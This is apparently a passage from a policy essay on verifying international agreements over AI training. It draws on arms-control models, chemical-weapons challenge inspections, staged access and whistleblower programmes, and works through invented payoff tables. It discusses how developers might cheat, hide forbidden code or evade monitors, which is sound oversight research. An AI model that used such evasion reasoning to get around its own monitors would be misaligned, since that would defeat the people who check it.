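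Finally, the verifier has to recognise a refusal. The disputes of 2026 were mostly about shorter visits, narrower scopes and missing files rather than outright refusals. OpenAI and Apollo publicly disagree about whether OpenAI has limited the access it promised. A verifier could not apply the table to such a case without first having an agreed list of what the developer must provide, a deadline for each item and a record of what arrived.

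Between rival states, even a clear refusal may be only weak evidence of a violation. Disclosure is likely to do serious harm, because the rival could use what it learns for its own military models, and no regulator can fine a government for refusing. Either state could also refuse for reasons unrelated to the training run, as the British institute may have discovered with American models. After a refusal, the two states would have to negotiate over what the developer could show instead.

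## How bargaining over disclosure can settle

When a developer and a verifier negotiate over access, the verifier has reason to ask for more than it needs, and the developer has reason to offer less than it could safely show. The developer in the invented case might claim that 200 lines of its code contain a valuable method and have nothing to do with hidden reasoning. The verifier could check both claims by reading the lines, but that would reveal the method the developer wants to protect.

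### Proving that a passage deserves secrecy

The economist Kenneth Arrow described this problem in 1962 for the sale of information. Buyers can't tell what information is worth until they have it, and then they no longer need to pay. Patents solve the problem for many inventions, because an inventor can publish the idea and still charge for its use. Patents would do little to protect a training method, because a rival could use it unnoticed inside a closed data centre.

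Unlike Arrow's buyer, a verifier should need only an assurance that the passage breaks no rule, not the information itself. A sealed check can sometimes give that assurance, but it can't show how valuable the passage is, so a developer can still exaggerate the harm disclosure would do.

A quota on withheld code would discourage the developer from exaggerating how much it needs to keep secret. For example, an agreement could let the developer withhold from human readers 200 of the 2,000 lines of code that run its model. Each ordinary line it withheld would leave one fewer for a real secret. Its choices would show the verifier the secret's location but not its content. But a forbidden connection may take only a few lines, so the withheld code would still need to be checked another way.

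### Why arms control is rare

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, ask why states pay for arms races when an agreement would leave both sides better off. Fear of cheating is only part of the answer, because a state could prove its compliance by letting inspectors go anywhere. But those inspectors would also learn where the state is weak.

In their model, one state may arm in secret while another watches it. In each period, a secret programme costs k and succeeds with probability λ. If it has not succeeded, the watching state detects it with probability τ. An agreement can deter cheating if

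δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k

Here S is the two sides' combined gain from an agreement, which limits how much the watching state can offer as a reward for compliance. W is the arming state's expected payoff once it has the new weapon, V is its payoff if the agreement collapses, and δ, a number below 1, discounts future payoffs. The left side is the reward multiplied by the chance of losing it, and the right side is the expected gain from cheating minus its cost. The faster a state can arm, and the more the weapon would change the balance of power, the more closely the other side has to watch.

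The openness that raises τ may also improve the watching state's prospects in a war or an arms race. Beyond some point, that state would gain more by exploiting what it had learned than by keeping the agreement. So τ must be high enough to deter cheating but low enough to stay below that point. If no value of τ meets both conditions, no agreement can work. If monitoring revealed only whether a state was complying, some level of it would always support an agreement, however strong the temptation to cheat.

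How much a state will disclose depends heavily on what other secrets it keeps in the same place. In Iraq, the office that hid Saddam Hussein's weapons programmes also ran his personal security, so inspectors could not investigate one without learning about the other. American officials took his obstruction as evidence of banned weapons, which he no longer had. The invented developer's disputed lines pose a similar problem.

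Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspections of land and air forces partly because they would have revealed how low its stocks had fallen. The great powers did limit large warships, which took years to build, usually in the open where spies could see them.

The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles shows how changing the inspection procedure can help negotiators reach agreement. The United States first proposed inspections "anytime anywhere", then concluded that it could not accept them on its own territory. It later proposed close inspection of a single production site, where a sensor would identify banned missiles without revealing the technical details of permitted ones. The Soviet Union could still have hidden some violations, but both governments judged the remaining risks acceptable.

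Coe and Vaynman's three groups of cases are arms races in which transparency conflicted with security, and they account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. That figure doesn't measure how much of the spending the conflict caused, and three groups are too few to show how often the conflict was decisive.

Their model may also understate the harm from exposing algorithms. In the model, exposure does harm only if the watching state breaks the agreement and uses what it has learned in a conflict. But a rival that learns a training method can use it to train permitted AI systems without breaking any rule, and the developer cannot undo the loss by ending inspections.

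### An invented bargain

Suppose the developer would gain 20 by cheating and lose 100 if caught, in whatever units it uses to compare money and security. Cheating would then leave it worse off on average once the chance of detection exceeds 20%. Suppose also that an agreement is worth 25 to the developer before subtracting the harm from leaks.

| Disclosure level | Chance of detection | Harm from leaks | Agreement's value after leaks | Expected result of cheating that gains 20 | Expected result of cheating that gains 60 |
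|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed answer | 15% | 1 | 24 | +5 | +45 |
| Check in a neutral facility | 50% | 5 | 20 | −30 | +10 |
| Open reading of the code | 90% | 40 | −15 | −70 | −30 |

When the developer would gain 20 by cheating, only the neutral facility works. The sealed answer leaves cheating profitable, and the developer would rather have no agreement than let the verifier read its code. When the gain is 60, the chance of detection has to exceed 60% to deter cheating. Only letting the verifier read the code achieves this, and the developer would still refuse, so no level of disclosure works.

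Better technology can raise the detection rate or reduce the harm to the developer. In the low-temptation case, a sealed program that detected 25% of violations would replace the neutral facility and save the developer 4. For the outcome to change in the high-temptation case, either the facility would have to detect more than 60% of violations or the harm from reading the code would have to fall below 25.

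Heavier penalties can make up for weak detection. With a penalty above 120, the neutral facility would deter even cheating that gains 60. But honest developers would also face the penalty if a check wrongly found them cheating. If the chance of that is 2%, an honest developer loses 2.4 on average under a penalty of 120, and 20 under a penalty of 1,000, which is most of the agreement's value. The threat of a penalty also deters a powerful state only if that state expects the others to impose it.

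Reciprocity helps most when the two sides have equally valuable secrets. If each side lost 40 from open reading but gained 30 by learning the other's methods, each would keep 15 of the agreement's value and could accept it even in the high-temptation case. A leader that lost 40 and gained only 5 would end up at −10, while a laggard that lost 5 and gained 30 would end up at 50. The laggard could keep the leader in the agreement by offering something else worth more than 10, such as trade concessions. Reciprocity does not remove the underlying conflict. Coe and Vaynman show in an online appendix that their main results still hold when both sides can arm.

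### Five possible settlements

| Settlement | What the developer gives up | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| No deal | Nothing | Nothing restrains either side |
| A coarser rule | Information about its chips, and some lawful uses of them | It can miss dangers that come from the design |
| Sealed checks | A few bits with each answer | Much of the equipment is untested |
| Broad mutual openness | Nearly all its methods | Secret projects can copy them |
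| Access in stages | More for as long as a doubt remains | States may be unwilling to start the process |

Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, argues that meaningful nuclear arms control is impossible because the United States wants to preserve the present order while China and Russia want to overturn it. Coe and Vaynman's model contradicts this, because in it good enough monitoring can deter even a hostile state. But monitoring can't create an interest in agreeing. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* points out that both sides must first be open to a deal in principle, and that each may give up shared benefits while it holds out for better terms.

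AI gives states another reason to refuse. A 2026 article in the defence magazine War on the Rocks considers an agreement that would only require the United States and China to declare large training runs in advance and let each other monitor them. A state that expected a small lead to become a lasting monopoly would have no reason to join, because declaring its runs in advance would help its rival catch up.

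The second settlement replaces a rule about design with one that is easier to check from outside. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China to stop the development of AI that is substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the invented run, and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, outside monitored sites.

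If frontier runs were banned, a verifier would not have to inspect their code. But a small unmonitored cluster could still carry out runs that the coalition meant to monitor. At full speed, 16 H100s would take about two years to reach 10²⁴ operations but only about a week to reach 10²². Scher and colleagues also want to restrict research into better algorithms, which would bring back much of the intrusion that a cap on computation avoids. They accept that under their agreement the United States would give up its lead and sensitive information might leak.

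Supporters of sealed checks, such as Shavit and Cankaya, try to keep the finer rule and reduce the harm from leaks instead. Coe and Vaynman think a third party that reported only whether a state complied could in principle avoid the conflict. The third party would need both sides' trust, which UN inspectors in Iraq lost after American intelligence reportedly penetrated their teams. Putting equipment from each side in the same sealed room would reduce the need for a trusted third party, if such equipment can be built.

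### Plan A

The AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, proposes that developers give up most of their secrecy. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July that the group wants to delay superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, making AI laboratories more transparent and spreading power across more companies and countries. The group's *AI 2040* presents this "Plan A" as a recommendation, not a prediction.

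Under the plan, the United States and China would monitor each other's research data centres, and almost all the code, documentation and experiments there would be public. Model weights and some of the data would stay secret. Each site could send out only about one megabyte a second, and anyone could examine that traffic. At that rate, sending out a one-terabyte model would take more than 11 days, but sending out an algorithm would take almost no time.

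Openness would settle the hypothetical dispute, since anyone could read the lines in question. It would also weaken the motive for breaking the rule. A company may now work on hidden reasoning because it fears a competitor will develop it first. If competitors could copy the result at once, the company would gain little from the work and would still make its models harder to supervise.

By the plan's very rough estimates, 67% of algorithmic progress would leak under full openness, 47% if researchers and inspectors worked inside a secure boundary and released redacted reports, and 14% if nobody inside could leave or communicate with the outside. If these guesses are about right, ordinary security protects only about half of the secrets, because researchers still know them when they go home. Confining the researchers would protect far more but would be very hard to sustain.

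The main objection to openness is that secret projects could use the published methods. The plan would respond by limiting the discovery of new methods. Leading companies and parts of the American government would probably oppose it, since they have the most to lose. In the hypothetical bargain, a leader that lost 40 and got little back would agree only if it valued the agreement at more than 40. A government might well value it that highly if it believed the agreement would prevent a catastrophe, but would not if it considered the danger remote.

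### Access in stages

An agreement can also leave open how much will finally be disclosed and increase access only while a doubt remains. The Chemical Weapons Convention does this through "managed access", which applies when one member state demands an inspection of a site in another. The treaty text in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* sets a deadline for each step.

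| Hours after the inspectors reach the country | What must have happened by then |
|---|---|
| 12 before arrival | The inspected state learns which site the inspectors will visit |
| 12 | The inspected state starts recording vehicles that leave the site |
| 24 | It accepts the requested boundary or proposes another |
| 36 | The inspectors reach the boundary and start watching the exits |
| 108 | The inspectors get access to the site |
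| 192 | The inspection ends, after at most 84 hours |

The last figure is for the slowest case. The US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Chemical Weapons Convention Bulletin* (2006) gives 111 hours as the latest finish when the two sides immediately agree on the boundary of a declared site.

Inside the boundary, the inspectors and the state negotiate how much the inspectors may see. The state can remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit chemical analysis to checking whether listed substances are present. It can also let the inspectors choose a set number of buildings at random, or admit only one inspector to a sensitive area. It must make every reasonable effort to show that whatever it has hidden is unrelated to the suspected violation, for example by lifting part of a cover. The state may use these measures to protect national security, but not to conceal a breach.

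Several of these measures have counterparts for code. Limiting chemical analysis to listed substances is like using a sealed program that reports only whether a forbidden connection is present. Random selection also works if the suspected violation could be anywhere. If it is in one of 40 files and inspectors open ten at random, they have a 25% chance of finding it while the other 30 files stay closed. That chance is enough to deter cheating in the low-temptation case. In the invented case, the inspectors already know where to look, so the developer would have to use a sealed check first and admit a single inspector only if the result remained unclear.

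A delay of 108 hours matters more for files than for factories, because a developer can delete a file in seconds, while chemicals can leave traces and trucks have to pass the gate. Staged access to training records therefore depends on commitments made before the dispute and on a rule that treats missing files as a breach.

Domestic law also has to let inspectors into private companies. Under rules from the US Bureau of Industry and Security, a challenge inspection proceeds under the convention's terms if the facility's owner consents, and the rules provide a separate procedure if the owner does not.

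### What inspectors must keep secret

No citizen of either the accusing or the inspected state may join a challenge inspection team. The team may not look for or record information clearly unrelated to the suspected violation, and must not keep irrelevant material. The inspected state can ask for confidential details to be left out of the version that other states receive. The accusing state may send an observer if the inspected state agrees, but the observer sees only what the inspected state permits.

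Negotiators could copy these duties into an AI treaty, but the duties mainly control what inspectors write down, and an inspector can remember a training method. The pay gap between inspectors and AI engineers would make the problem worse. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, put the salaries of nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, compared with perhaps $500,000 to $3 million for senior engineers at frontier AI companies. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the convention's inspections, also limits employment to seven years. An AI inspector who left under similar terms could go straight to a competitor of the company they had inspected.

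A treaty could bar former inspectors from the industry for a time. If efficiency improves threefold a year, a tenfold lead would lose most of its value during a ban of about two years. The ban would be hard to enforce against a government that had sent the inspector to spy. An article in War on the Rocks therefore argues that the inspected party should be able to verify what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on, rather than rely on promises to ignore secrets. The article concedes that nobody knows whether this is possible against a determined state.

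### From an alarm to a finding

The convention has gentler steps for doubts that don't yet justify an inspection. According to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, a state that receives a question about its compliance has ten days to answer it and explain why the answer resolves the matter. The state that asked can also put its question through the OPCW's Executive Council, ask for a group of experts to examine the evidence, and request a special session of the Council. If the doubt remains after 60 days, it can ask for a special session of all the members. It can demand an inspection at any point, and the request stands unless three quarters of the Council vote within 12 hours to stop it as frivolous or abusive.

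An AI agreement could adapt these steps for an alarm about a training run:

1. On day 0, the verifier identifies the disputed record and the rule, and the developer must preserve everything connected with the run.
2. By day 3, a sealed facility repeats the disputed step on different machines. If the mismatch remains, it looks for the first point where the record departs from the rerun. A flipped bit would normally start as one wrong number on one chip, whereas undeclared training would change many weights at once.
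3. By day 13, the developer explains the mismatch and supplies evidence, such as the chip's error log.
4. By day 30, experts from other countries test this explanation inside the facility and report only whether it fits the record.
5. By day 45, the developer gives one or two inspectors managed access to the disputed code.
6. By day 60, a panel decides whether the cause was an error or cheating.

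An honest developer should usually pass each stage, and a cheat should usually fail it. Suppose one alarm in 20 is due to cheating, and that cheats fail a stage 90% of the time and honest developers fail it 10%.

| Stages failed in a row | Probability of cheating |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5% |
| 1 | 32% |
| 2 | 81% |
| 3 | 97% |

If a developer passes the first stage, the probability that it cheated falls to 0.6%. The agreement could treat any probability above 95% as a finding of cheating and close a case early if the probability fell below 1%. For cases that end in between, it could require an error to be recorded and the developer to be checked more often for the next year. An honest developer would then escape punishment, while a cheating one would have to avoid detection repeatedly. The calculation assumes that the stages fail for unrelated reasons. If the same unusual code caused three tests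 to give wrong results, they would count as only one piece of evidence.

Someone also has to bear the cost of a false accusation. Pausing a run on 11,600 chips for 60 days would waste about 696,000 chip-days, or $33 million at $2 per chip-hour, and a rival could raise alarms just to cause delays. After a challenge inspection, the OPCW's Executive Council reviews whether the accusing state abused its right to request one and, if so, considers making it pay some of the costs. An AI agreement could also let training continue until stage 4 unless the alarm concerned an immediate danger.

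In practice, the OPCW has relied on the gentler steps. UNIDIR (2023), the UN's disarmament research institute, found that the OPCW had successfully handled a range of shortfalls through informal clarification, technical help and Council decisions that set targets. States have been much more reluctant to demand inspections. The OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (July 2025) still dealt with preparing for one.

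Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that states tend not to demand a challenge inspection when the suspect has a powerful ally. They propose letting unusual patterns in computing activity trigger an inspection automatically, so that no government has to make the accusation. This would help when a violator has such an ally, but every false alarm would also start an international procedure. The early stages would therefore have to be cheap and confidential enough for honest developers to go through them often.

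### Evidence from people

Some evidence of cheating can be gathered without access to code. Baker and colleagues count whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence as three of their six layers of verification. All three have precedents, and whistleblower programmes could start soon because they need no new technology. How well they would work is unclear, since that depends on how many people know about a violation, how loyal those people are and how well they lie.

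Even a modest chance of a tip-off can change the bargain. If a sealed answer detects 15% of violations and a whistleblower programme independently detects 10%, the combined chance of detection is 1 − (0.85 × 0.9) = 23.5%, which is enough to deter cheating that gains 20. The developer would then not need the neutral facility, provided the whistleblowers reported the violation without revealing the method.

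In the high-temptation case, the number of accomplices matters more. If 50 employees know about a violation and each has a 1% chance of reporting it, there is a 39% chance that at least one will. Together with the neutral facility, this raises the chance of detection to about 70%, above the 60% needed for deterrence. With five accomplices, the chance of detection is about 52%, which is too low. A developer that let AI systems do most of the forbidden work might need very few accomplices.

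Baker and colleagues suggest narrow, non-public reporting channels, which would limit both leaks and false accusations. Interviews could also be narrow and avoid asking how the model works. For example, an interviewer might ask ten engineers separately whether information passes between reasoning steps without becoming text, and then compare their answers.

Human sources in Iraq proved both valuable and unreliable. Coe and Vaynman recount that the outside world discovered hidden parts of Iraq's nuclear and biological programmes only after Saddam's son-in-law defected over a family quarrel. In 2002, American intelligence agencies concluded that Iraq was still pursuing banned weapons, largely because they assumed it was good at hiding them. Intelligence can justify a closer look, but it is hard to show to a third party without exposing the source.

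States could still agree not to obstruct each other's intelligence gathering. Andersson Sundén and colleagues examined 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015 and found ten clauses protecting monitoring by satellites and similar means, all in treaties between two states. A comparable clause for AI could forbid hiding data centres or disguising their power use, which would help the verifier find undeclared sites without seeing any code.

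### Three inspections or seven

Two sides may accept inspection in principle but fail to agree on how much to allow. According to War on the Rocks, the United States and the Soviet Union came close to this position in early 1963, in talks on a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists couldn't always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the ban needed inspections. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three a year, and the United States asked for seven. The two sides also disagreed over procedures and wording. The numbers were political judgments about how much doubt each government could accept, not technical results.

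Technical experts could not have settled the matter alone, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose one of the year's unexplained tremors is a secret test, and inspectors choose at random which tremors to investigate.

| Unexplained tremors a year | Chance of detection with three inspections | Chance of detection with seven inspections |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30% | 70% |
| 20 | 15% | 35% |
| 50 | 6% | 14% |

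If deterrence required a 20% chance of detection, three inspections would be enough for ten unexplained tremors. For 20 tremors, three would be too few but seven would be enough, and for 50, even seven would be too few. Better seismology would reduce the number of unexplained tremors, but the governments would still have to agree on how tempted each side was to cheat. The parties to an AI agreement would have the same argument over how many training segments to rerun or how many files to open.

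War on the Rocks also argues that better technology may not steadily make agreement easier, because the AI systems that help a verifier find a forbidden run can also extract secrets from data that seemed harmless. A series of compliance reports may reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and records of chip failures may show how reliable a country's computing is. The verifier can combine these with satellite images, job advertisements and publications, and can store the data to reanalyse with better systems years later.

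Suppose that better analysis raised the neutral facility's detection rate in the invented bargain from 50% to 70%. If the harm from leaks also rose, from 5 to 15, an agreement would become possible even when cheating gains 60, and the developer would still keep 10 of its value. If the harm rose to 30, the developer would reject the facility in both cases, including the one where it had worked before. Strict limits on what leaves the sealed room would prevent some of the added harm, but they would not stop the verifier from learning more from power use, staffing and other evidence outside the room.

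Domestic politics can make the problem worse. When negotiators limit inspections to protect secrets, opponents of the agreement can point to the remaining doubt and demand more access. In 1963, the governments signed a treaty that left out underground tests, which would have needed intrusive inspections. The closest equivalent for AI would be a cap on the computation used in training, with no rule on hidden reasoning.
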